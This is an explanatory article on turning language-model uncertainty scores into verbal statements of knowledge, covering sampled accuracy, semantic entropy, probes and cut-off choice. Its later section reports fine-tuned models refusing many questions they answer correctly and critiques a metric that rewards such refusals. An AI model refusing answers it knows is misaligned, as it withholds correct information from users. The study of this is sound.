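# Turning a language model's uncertainty scores into statements of what it knows

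## What a verbal knowledge state is and why one would want it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The finished text doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer nine times in ten or produced it once by luck. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that current models almost always sound confident, even when they are wrong.

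Researchers can recover part of the missing information as an uncertainty score. This number is computed from a model's outputs or internal activations and indicates how likely the model's answer is to be right or how much its answers vary. A verbal knowledge state is a phrase from a small set, such as "I know this" or "I am not sure", that is used in place of the number and expresses whether, or how well, the model knows the answer.

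### From one question to one reply

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with the question "Who was the first president of the USA?" The model picks its tokens partly at random, so ten attempts at this question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable tokens more often.

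Suppose nine of the ten sampled answers name George Washington and one names somebody else. A researcher grades them against a reference answer, which is the answer that a dataset counts as correct, and gets a sampled accuracy of 0.9. If the researcher treats any accuracy above, say, 0.7 as known, the question falls into the state "I know this", and the reply can include that state along with the answer. Yang and colleagues suggest two ways to express it. One keeps the number ("I'm about 90% confident") and the other uses only words ("I'm absolutely certain that George Washington was the first president of the USA"). The second form shows a difficulty with using words, since "absolutely certain" is a little too strong for a model that got one attempt in ten wrong.

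A reference answer is available only while somebody is building or testing the system. When a user asks a real question, neither the user nor the model has one. One solution is to measure agreement, the share of sampled answers that have the most common meaning, which needs no reference answer. The other is to train the model while reference answers are available, so that it later produces a suitable knowledge state without them.

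Two kinds of training are mainly used for this. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers collect prompts paired with desired replies and adjust the model's parameters to make those replies more probable. Yang and colleagues did this with 8,000 trivia questions. If the model's own sampled accuracy on a question reached the cut-off, the desired reply was a correct answer, preceded in some versions by a statement of confidence. Otherwise, the desired reply was a fixed apology for being unable to answer.

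In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded replies more probable. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules may encourage guessing, and adds a second reward term that depends on the knowledge state. Like most of the training evidence in this field, its evidence comes from short factual questions and small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

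### Two readers

A state has two possible readers. One is the user, who reads it to decide how far to trust the answer, for instance whether to copy a date into a document or look it up first. The middle states are useful for this decision. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, consider answers in which the model has 60% confidence, and suppose that 60% of them are right. With 100 such questions, abstention (declining to answer) loses 60 correct answers to avoid 40 errors. Plain answers give the user all 40 errors with no warning. A hedge, meaning a word or phrase such as "probably" that weakens a claim, keeps the 60 correct answers and attaches a warning to the 40 errors, but it attaches the same warning to the correct answers, so the user still has to check them.

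A statement of uncertainty also affects the model that produces it. Each token depends on the text already in the context, so writing "I am not sure" before an answer changes the probabilities of what comes next. It may make a hedge or a refusal more likely, and in an agent (a model that can call tools such as a search engine) it may make a search more likely. Yona and colleagues argue that a model's awareness of its own uncertainty matters more as agents spread. Without some signal of that uncertainty, the software around the model has to decide when to search based only on the type of question. The paper cites several studies in which search agents looked things up far more often than necessary.

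These readers need different things. A user untrained in the system needs phrases whose ordinary meaning fits the odds. A fine-tuned model could in principle learn to respond to any label that was paired with the right behaviour in training. A set of states that works well in a prompt may therefore be useless when shown to users, so each use needs its own test.

### Why convert the number at all

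One reason to want a verbal knowledge state is that a model may hold information it fails to express. If so, the state might help to get the right answer out, as well as warn that the model's answer could be wrong.

The evidence that language models hold more knowledge than their answers show is fairly strong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to each question. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after seeing the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counted a fact as known only if the model could usually answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the answer is the club in one direction and the band in the other. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, leading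 models at the time, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when they had to answer directly, without intermediate reasoning.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because a single success is enough for a fact to count as "encoded", while a single failure rules out "known". But a gap remains even on easier questions that follow the direction of the original text, where GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded.

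The gap can be larger in smaller models. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and trained a simple classifier to recognise right answers from the models' internal activations. The classifier was better than the models' output probabilities at ranking right answers above wrong ones, by a relative margin of 40% on average (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, it ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

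Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models encoded but could not recall directly. A verbal state that picked out the questions about those facts would show where extra computation helps. When the right answer never surfaced in 1,000 attempts, a score based on sampled answers can't show whether the model encodes it, because a thousand wrong answers look the same either way.

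The other reason for converting scores, Dong and colleagues argue, is that raw numbers lack meaning for a model and a phrase about knowing or not knowing is more useful to it. Earlier work put the scores straight into the training prompt, so that a question about the cast of *An Officer and a Gentleman* ended with a confidence of 0.833 and an entropy value. The argument is a hypothesis, though not an unreasonable one, because training text presumably contains many sentences that follow "I'm not sure" and very few that follow an entropy score.

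The paper's own comparison gives this idea some support. When phrases replaced the numbers in the supervised fine-tuning of Llama3-8B, precision (the share of questions within the model's knowledge that it answers correctly) rose by about two percentage points on average. But the swap also collapsed a pair of scores into four categories, which may be easier to learn from whatever they are called. A cleaner test would give the same four categories arbitrary names and check whether precision still rose.

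The case against a bare number is easier to make for human readers, because few people can interpret an entropy of 0.45, and even a percentage leaves out why the model is unsure. Yona and colleagues point out that an ambiguous question and a missing fact call for different replies, such as "It depends on what you meant" and "I do not recall". A short list of phrases can distinguish the two cases, but only if someone has designed it to.

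### Right about the world, or right about the model

A statement of confidence can be accurate in two senses. Calibration is agreement between expressed confidence and the rate of correct answers, so a well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it expresses 80% confidence. Faithfulness is agreement between expressed confidence and the model's internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) defines internal confidence as the rate at which further sampled answers would not contradict the statement, and expressed confidence as how certain the statement sounds to a reader. Faithfulness is judged separately for each claim. In an example from *MetaFaith* (2025), a reply describes Obama as an American politician, "possibly born in 1961", hedging only the birth year. The reply is faithful if the model's sampled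 answers vary on the year but not on the profession.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives the same answer to each one ten times out of ten, and is wrong on 40 of them. If it begins every reply with "I am certain", it is faithful, because it would repeat every answer if asked again, but it is badly calibrated, because only 60% of its answers are right. If it begins every reply with "I am about 60% sure", it is perfectly calibrated but no longer faithful. Neither version helps the user tell the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones. A score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is a further property, called discrimination.

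Cases like the 40 are common enough to have names. *KScope* (2025), a scheme for classifying what models know, lists "consistent wrong knowledge" as a separate status. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes". They prefer faithfulness as a goal because it depends only on the model's internal state, which is in principle available to the model, whereas calibration and discrimination depend on facts the model may lack. That seems right about feasibility, but it is less comforting to the user, because a faithful "I am certain" can make a wrong date look reliable.

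Basing the states on sampled accuracy favors calibration, because accuracy is measured against the reference answer, while basing them on agreement favors faithfulness.

### What "knowing" stands for

The idea of sorting questions by what a model knows took a recognisable shape in 2023. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, drew a "Know-Unknow Quadrant", with one axis for the knowledge a model has stored and another for its ability to understand and use that knowledge. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, used the similar four-way division that Donald Rumsfeld popularised as US defence secretary, with an example in each cell:

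| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Known known: the boiling point of water | Known unknown: the number of planets in the universe |
| **Unknown** | Unknown known: how to tell the stomach to digest | Unknown unknown: how gravity works, before its discovery |

Both groups then built datasets around the known unknowns, in which "unknown" mostly meant that nobody could give a definite answer. Yin and colleagues collected 1,032 such questions ("Are we alone in the universe?" is typical) and added 2,337 answerable from Wikipedia. Amayuelas and colleagues gathered 6,884 questions, about half of them unanswerable.

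Labels of this kind are the same for every model, which is convenient but limits what they can show. Li and colleagues note that a particular model may be unable to answer a question even when the answer is in the training data. Yin and colleagues, for example, presumed that models had the knowledge to answer the Wikipedia questions, but GPT-4, the best model they tested, got 42.64% of them right. A model could have refused every unanswerable question in the set and still have answered many of the others without knowing the answers.

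A label fitted to one model needs a working definition of what that model knows. The quadrants did not provide one; *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls them conceptual and lacking in formalization. Philosophy offers several competing definitions. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five standard ones, which differ over whether knowledge requires a justification, for instance, or a coherent set of beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, a model might complete a sentence about Germany's capital with "Berlin" and a reworded version with "Hamburg". Whether that model knows the capital depends on the definition, and when Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different ones.

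Most researchers avoid the dispute by measuring whether the model can answer the question correctly. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes this as the most common definition of knowledge in language models. Yang and colleagues explicitly shift their attention from "knowledge" to "questions", reasoning that a model's internal workings are hard to inspect but its right and wrong answers can be observed directly.

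Using sampled accuracy as a stand-in for knowledge has drawbacks. A lucky guess counts as knowledge, and random guessing on a yes-or-no question gives a sampled accuracy of about 0.5. If an answer is detectable in the model's activations but never appears in its output, as Gekhman and colleagues found for some questions, the model counts as ignorant. Rewording a question can also move it across the cut-off. In most systems built on this definition, "I know this" therefore means only that the model usually produced the dataset's answer over several attempts at this question in this wording.

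## Computing the uncertainty score

A statement of what a model knows can be based on sampled accuracy or on other scores. Six scores recur in the research, and they differ in what they measure, how much computation they take and whether they need a reference answer.

| Score | What it measures | Cost for one question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | How probable the model finds this exact string | One answer, plus access to token probabilities | Not needed |
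| P(True) | How probable the word "True" is when a prompt asks whether the answer is right | One answer and one more token | Not needed |
| Agreement | Share of sampled answers with the most common meaning | Several answers, often 5 to 20, and a comparison of their meanings | Not needed |
| Sampled accuracy | Share of sampled answers that match the reference answer | Several answers and a grader | Needed for every question |
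| Semantic entropy | How widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings | Several answers and a comparison of their meanings | Not needed |
| Linear probe | Whether the model's activations resemble those on earlier uncertain questions | One pass through the model, once the probe exists | Needed for some probes, in training only |

One example can illustrate most of them. Suppose we ask a model six times what year a company launched. It answers 1998 five times, in various wordings, and 1999 once.

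### Scores from a single answer

The cheapest score multiplies probabilities that the model has already computed. For an answer with tokens t₁ to tₙ:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks with every token. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73 and ten give 0.35, even if the model is no less confident in the fact. Length normalisation takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 in both cases.

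Another problem is that a model spreads its probability over many phrasings of one answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The split between phrasings can also shift with the prompt. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. A reworded prompt with the same information changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the probability that the case is urgent is 0.60 both times.

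The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores on five sets of factual questions. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, raw answer probability had an average AUROC of 0.555, length-normalised probability 0.648, and agreement among 20 samples 0.736.

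P(True) gets around the wording problem by asking about the answer instead of scoring its text. A second prompt contains the question and the model's answer and asks whether the answer is true, and the score is the probability of the token "True":

P(True) = P("True" | question, answer, request for a verdict)

Its quality depends heavily on the model. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested this basic version on seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, AUROC ranged from 0.737 for one Gemma model to 0.890 for the largest Qwen2.5 model. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, it ranged from 0.609 to 0.799. Another version also shows the model some alternative answers that it has sampled, but this loses most of the savings in computation.

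### Agreement and sampled accuracy

Both of these scores are simple fractions of the K sampled answers:

agreement = (answers in the largest group with one meaning) / K

sampled accuracy = (answers that match the reference answer) / K

In the example, agreement is 5/6, or 0.83. Sampled accuracy is also 0.83 if the company launched in 1998, but it is 0.17 if the company launched in 1999 and 0 if it launched in any other year. The six answers are the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell the cases apart without the reference answer.

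A system built on sampled accuracy therefore needs a substitute once it is deployed. The substitute can be agreement, a probe, or a state estimator, which is a model trained to predict the state from the question alone.

Agreement is the easiest of these to adopt. Ni and colleagues tested a similar score, the share of samples that mean the same as the model's temperature-zero answer, which avoids sorting all the samples into groups. On TriviaQA, this share was highly correlated with sampled accuracy, although it was generally too high. Its AUROC was 0.902 there but only 0.554 on 2WikiMultihopQA, where a question requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A model with 32 billion parameters did hardly better on 2WikiMultihopQA, at 0.566.

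A model that repeats its mistakes as consistently as its correct answers would produce this result. Sampling more answers can't fix that, but reference answers can help. Ni and colleagues trained a confidence predictor first on agreement scores and then on just 1,000 questions with graded answers. Its AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA was 0.821. Part of the gain may come from learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, since the training data included questions from the same dataset.

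### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy takes into account the whole spread of meanings, while agreement depends only on the largest group. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it more widely. The method has four steps.

1. Sample K answers to the same question at a temperature above zero. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used ten.
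2. Group the answers by meaning. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text implies another, compares them in pairs. Two answers share a meaning if each implies the other. A new answer joins an existing group if it passes this test, and otherwise starts a group of its own.
3. Add up the probability of each group. In the simplest version, a group of n answers has probability p = n/K.
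4. Take the entropy of these probabilities: H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

In the example, the groups have probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6. The large group contributes 0.15 to the sum and the single odd answer contributes 0.30, so the semantic entropy is 0.45 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The entropy would be zero if all six answers agreed and ln 6, or 1.79, if they all differed.

Entropy adds the most information beyond agreement when no answer has a majority. Six answers split evenly between two groups have an agreement of 0.5, and so do six answers where three match and the other three differ from them and from each other. The entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 1.24 in the second. This difference can matter because a model split between two answers may call for a different reply from one that is guessing at random.

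Papers differ on the third step. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false output, counts answers as above. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another such benchmark, weights each answer by its likelihood under the model before adding up each group, as the original method did. The two approaches can give very different scores. Suppose the five answers saying 1998 are full sentences and the answer saying 1999 is a bare number. Long strings have low probabilities, so the bare number could have half of the total weight, and the entropy would rise from 0.45 to 0.69. If the lone answer were an improbable string with 5% of the weight, the entropy would fall to 0.20.

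Kossen and colleagues used counts, partly to avoid this problem with length. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also objects that small perturbations of the model can change likelihoods a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly, so the choice seems to make little difference to discrimination on average. But a verbal state depends on where a single question's score falls relative to a cut-off, so counts look like the safer default. Counts also work when a model's token probabilities are unavailable.

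Papers also scale the score differently. *HalluScan* divides the entropy by its maximum, ln K, which turns 0.45 into 0.25. With base-2 logarithms, the same six answers score 0.65. A cut-off copied from one paper will therefore put questions in the wrong state if the system uses another paper's formula.

Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of tasks and models, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for the version of P(True) with sampled alternatives and 0.691 for an entropy computed over strings instead of meanings. They claim only to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. An error that the model learned from its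 training data and repeats every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

### Predicting the score from internal activations

Ten samples per question make an answer roughly ten times as expensive. A linear probe avoids most of that cost. It is a small classifier that takes the model's activations at one layer and one token, a list of numbers h, and computes

P(high uncertainty) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

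where w and b are weights learned in training.

Kossen and colleagues trained such probes to predict semantic entropy. For each training question, they stored the activations from one answer, sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, computed the entropy from counts, and labelled it high or low. This requires no reference answers. The trained probe needs activations from only one answer. It can also use activations from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, but the results are slightly worse.

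The probes distinguished high semantic entropy from low with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95. Some of the highest scores overstate how well the probes work. One medical dataset contained many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because their answers have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well by recognising the question type. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data had contained no such passages.

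The alternative is to train a probe on whether answers are correct, as Gekhman and colleagues did. This requires reference answers, and the probe may depend more on the training data. In Kossen and colleagues' tests, the two kinds of probe were about equally good at spotting wrong answers on familiar datasets. On unfamiliar ones, the entropy probes' AUROC was 0.08 to 0.11 higher for short answers from three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. The entropy probes still did worse than semantic entropy computed from actual samples.

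### Settings that move the score

The same model can get quite different scores on the same question, depending on how the researcher collects and compares the answers.

Temperature has the most direct effect. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the answers in the example were single tokens with probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6 at temperature 1, the more likely answer would have a probability of 0.96 at temperature 0.5 and 0.69 at temperature 2. At temperature zero every sample is the same, so agreement is 1 and semantic entropy is 0 regardless of what the model knows. A cut-off is therefore valid only at the temperature used when choosing it.

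The number of samples determines how noisy the score is. If the model answers 1998 five times in six over the long run, six samples will split five to one only 40% of the time. About a third of the time all six will be 1998, and in the remaining quarter at least two will give a different answer. In Ni and colleagues' tests, average AUROC rose from 0.680 with two samples to 0.714 with five, 0.728 with ten and 0.736 with twenty, so the later samples raised it much less than the early ones.

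The wording of a prompt changes the probabilities used to compute every score. Grouping answers by meaning reduces this effect. Dixon found that grouped probabilities, after calibration, stayed largely stable when the prompt was paraphrased, but the order of the evidence in the prompt still affected them. Some methods use this sensitivity to measure uncertainty. SPUQ, for example, rewrites the question several times and measures whether the answer stays the same, which may reveal uncertainty that resampling a fixed prompt would miss.

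The grouping method can distort the score as much as any of these settings. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the test put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. If three of the five answers in the running example had given a full date, agreement would drop from 0.83 to 0.5 and semantic entropy would rise from 0.45 to 1.01, with no change in the model's knowledge.

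Looser tests can make the opposite mistake and group answers that differ in meaning. Cao and colleagues allow two answers to share a group if neither contradicts the other, which would probably keep the date and the year together. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts each answer into a vector and groups answers whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.75. Sentences that differ only in the year can be very similar by this measure, so 1998 and 1999 could land in one group, which would make the entropy zero.

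### How the scores compare

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the broadest recent test. Black-box methods use only a model's text output, so the study leaves out token probabilities and probes. It covers 24 methods and four models (two small Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini). The study used 500 questions from each dataset and generally took five samples at temperature 1 for methods that needed repeated answers. The averages below are for three datasets of open-ended questions.

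| Method | How it gets a score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model reasons, answers and writes down a number | 0.722 |
| Semantic entropy | Groups five samples and uses counts | 0.761 |
| VPD, one pass | The model lists candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1 | 0.771 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Measures how far the samples contradict the chosen answer | 0.783 |
| DiNCo | Combines agreement with stated confidence, discounted if rival answers also get high confidence | 0.817 |
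| VPD, five samples | Averages the one-pass version over samples | 0.825 |
| SteerConf | Asks for confidence under prompts that encourage caution or boldness, and rewards stability | 0.826 |

Semantic entropy does worse here than its reputation suggests, possibly in part because its scores are coarse. Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so the version based on counts can take only seven values, and many questions tie. SelfCheckGPT uses continuous contradiction scores and has fewer ties.

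The top three methods all have the model compare candidate answers or state its confidence repeatedly. Even in a single pass, listing candidates (VPD) did slightly better than semantic entropy with five samples. VPD includes a "None of the above" option, so the model can assign some probability to answers it has not listed.

No method was best in every case, and a method that separated right answers from wrong ones well could still give scores far from the model's actual accuracy. On conversational questions, SteerConf's most cautious prompt lowered GPT-5-mini's confidence so much that the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy reached 44 percentage points. The gap was about 1 point when the model was asked once in the ordinary way. If a system used a fixed cut-off to turn those SteerConf scores into states, the model would say "I am not sure" about many answers it gets right.

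The fourth dataset, TruthfulQA, uses multiple-choice questions built around common misconceptions. Semantic entropy's AUROC dropped to 0.692 there, while a method that has the model argue for each option before rating them all reached 0.858. The drop fits semantic entropy's weakness at detecting errors the model makes consistently, although the change to multiple choice may account for some of it.

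Cao and colleagues' clustered self-assessment combines sampling with P(True). The model gives one temperature-zero answer and eight further samples, and an NLI model groups them. Each group becomes an option in a multiple-choice question, followed by "None of the above". The model then answers this question, and the score is the probability it gives to the letter of the original answer:

score = e^(z for that letter) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

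where z is the raw value the model computes for each token before converting it into a probability. In the running example the options would be 1998, 1999 and "None of the above". The model doesn't see that 1998 won by five to one, because the samples serve only to find the candidates. This gives the method some chance against consistent errors. If all the samples gave the same wrong year, agreement would be 1, but the model could still put some of its probability on "None of the above".

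Across the seven models, AUROC was between 0.924 and 0.940 on TriviaQA and between 0.821 and 0.853 on Natural Questions. Both the grouping and the extra samples contributed. With ungrouped samples as the options, the ranges fell to 0.874–0.914 and 0.741–0.787, presumably because duplicates of the right answer split its probability. Without the extra samples, the method reduces to plain P(True). With Qwen2.5-32B, two extra samples were enough to compete with some older methods that used sixteen.

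Calibration improved as well. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the uncertainty score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. On TriviaQA it was 0.072 to 0.118 for clustered self-assessment and 0.094 to 0.158 for semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These figures can't be compared directly with Wang and Zhang's because the models, questions and numbers of samples differ. The method requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

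Both comparisons concern single questions. In an agent, an early mistake carries over into later steps, and tools can return wrong information that no score computed from the model will reflect. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number.

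## Choosing the number of states and the cut-offs between them

The simplest scheme divides a single score into ranges and gives each range a verbal state, with higher scores expressing a stronger claim to know. The designer has to decide how many ranges to use and where each one ends. Raising the cut-off between "I don't know" and "I know this" makes the model withhold more wrong answers, but also more correct ones. The best cut-off therefore depends on how bad it is to give a wrong answer compared with withholding a correct one.

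### Cut-offs from costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstention earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − c(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Cut-off | Right answers needed out of ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
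| 3 | 0.75 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |

The last column uses sampled accuracy to estimate p. When c is 9 and nine out of ten answers are right, answering does only as well as abstaining.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to Chow's 1970 work. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating it in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a confidence target t. They suggest the same three targets, but they give a penalty of 2 for the target of 0.75, where the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a cut-off of 0.67.

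When abstaining earns nothing, the cut-off depends only on the ratio of the penalty for a wrong answer to the reward for a right one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 0.15 points for a right answer and deducts 0.85 for a wrong one, so the cut-off is 0.85. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns a points, the cut-off is (a + c) / (1 + c). One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7. A higher cut-off also suits a user with a good reference book to hand, because a refusal does that user little harm.

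The same method works for more than two states, provided each state has its own payoffs. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of scoring rules for multiple-choice tests, includes a scheme with three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Expected score | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | p | p is below 0.67 |
| Middle | +2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | p is between 0.67 and 0.8 |
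| High | +3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | p is above 0.8 |

Each cut-off is the probability of being correct at which two levels have the same expected score. The middle level is useful only because of its payoffs. If a wrong answer at that level lost 3 marks instead of 2, all three expected scores would be equal at a probability of 0.75, and the middle level would never be the best choice. A middle state in a chatbot likewise needs a purpose, such as prompting the user to check the answer.

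All of this assumes that p is a probability. A semantic entropy of 0.45 is not a probability, and agreement is often higher than the true rate of correct answers. A designer must first recalibrate the score, using graded questions to measure how often the model is right at each level.

Recalibration may not carry over to questions from a different dataset. Moon compared two methods on small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One applied a cut-off to recalibrated P(True), and the other used a prompt that stated the threshold and told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". When the calibration questions came from the test datasets, the cut-off did clearly better than the prompt at a threshold of 0.5, but its advantage at 0.75 was uncertain. When the calibration questions came from TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, another set of factual questions, the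 cut-off did worse than the prompt at 0.75.

A prompt can state the cut-off and leave the comparison to the model, but models may not apply it reliably. In Moon's tests, adding a line that offered "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated cut-off of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the cut-off even when the prompt supplied the probability that their answer was right. Larger models may do somewhat better. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the cut-off rose, but all four would have scored higher at 0.75 and 0.9 if they had always abstained. For now, it seems safer to let ordinary software compare the score with the cut-off.

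### Cut-offs from data and from convention

Few of the papers that train models on knowledge states start from costs. One alternative is to set a minimum accuracy for each state. *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (2026) sorts questions into "Know", "Sciolism" (superficial knowledge) and "Unknow", with a target of 90% accuracy for "Know". The lowest accuracy it measured in that state was 93.61%. The 90% target matches the cost method's cut-off for c = 9, although a state that averages 90% can include questions with accuracy well below that.

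A percentile cut-off instead labels a fixed share of questions as known, such as the third with the lowest entropy; Liang and colleagues (2024) use percentile labels. This works for scores that are not probabilities and gives every state enough training examples, but the share stays the same however hard the questions are. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counted a question as known only if Llama-2-7b-chat answered it correctly ten times out of ten. The model knew 45% of TriviaQA questions by this standard, but only 25% of Natural Questions. A percentile rule that labelled 45% of each dataset as known would include many Natural Questions items that the model got wrong at least once.

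*KA2L* (2026) also uses data to set its cut-off on semantic entropy, choosing the value that minimises a mean squared error. Its examples show that a middle range can contain questions the model answers inconsistently. When asked where Häagen-Dazs comes from, the model sometimes gave the right answer, the United States, and sometimes said Poland or Scandinavia.

Other cut-offs are conventions. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) labels a question known if at least seven sampled answers are right, labels it unknown if at least seven are wrong, and drops the rest. This gives training a clear contrast, but it makes the two states look better separated than they would be in use, where people will also ask questions that fall in between.

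Researchers can also train a model with each of several cut-offs and keep the best. Cheng and colleagues did this with cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0, using their "Idk" (I don't know) dataset, which they built from TriviaQA with ten samples per question. They trained the model to give either a correct answer or a fixed refusal, as Yang and colleagues did. After supervised fine-tuning, a higher cut-off led to fewer correct answers and more correct refusals. The sum of the two, which the paper calls the truthful rate, went up.

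The paper concludes that a high cut-off makes the model more truthful, but its measure is biased towards that result. A refusal counts as correct if the question is labelled "unknown", and the cut-off determines the label. At a cut-off of 1.0, the model gets full credit for refusing a question it answers correctly nine times in ten. If the cut-off were above 1, every question would be labelled "unknown", and a model that refused them all would have a truthful rate of 100%.

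The model trained with a cut-off of 1.0 answered 28.6% of the test questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly, and refused the rest. It was right in 83% of the cases where it answered, which is enough for c = 3 but not for c = 9, which requires 90%. It also refused 19.2% of all test questions that the original model had answered correctly ten times out of ten. Even the strictest labels did not produce a model that reached 90%, because the trained model could only partly predict which label a question had.

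*Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses two cut-offs. Questions that score at or above the upper one count as known, those below the lower one as unknown, and those in between as uncertain. Contrastive learning then trains the model to bring its internal representations of a question with good replies closer together and to push those with bad replies away. The good reply is a correct answer for known and uncertain questions, and "I don't know" for unknown ones. The middle state affects the training examples, but the finished model still either answers or refuses.

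The paper compares three values of the lower cut-off for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters:

| Lower cut-off | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Correct refusals, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.7% | 34.5% | 77.2% | 62.2% |
| 0.7 | 37.3% | 40.9% | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| 0.9 | 15.7% | 57.9% | 73.6% | 63.8% |

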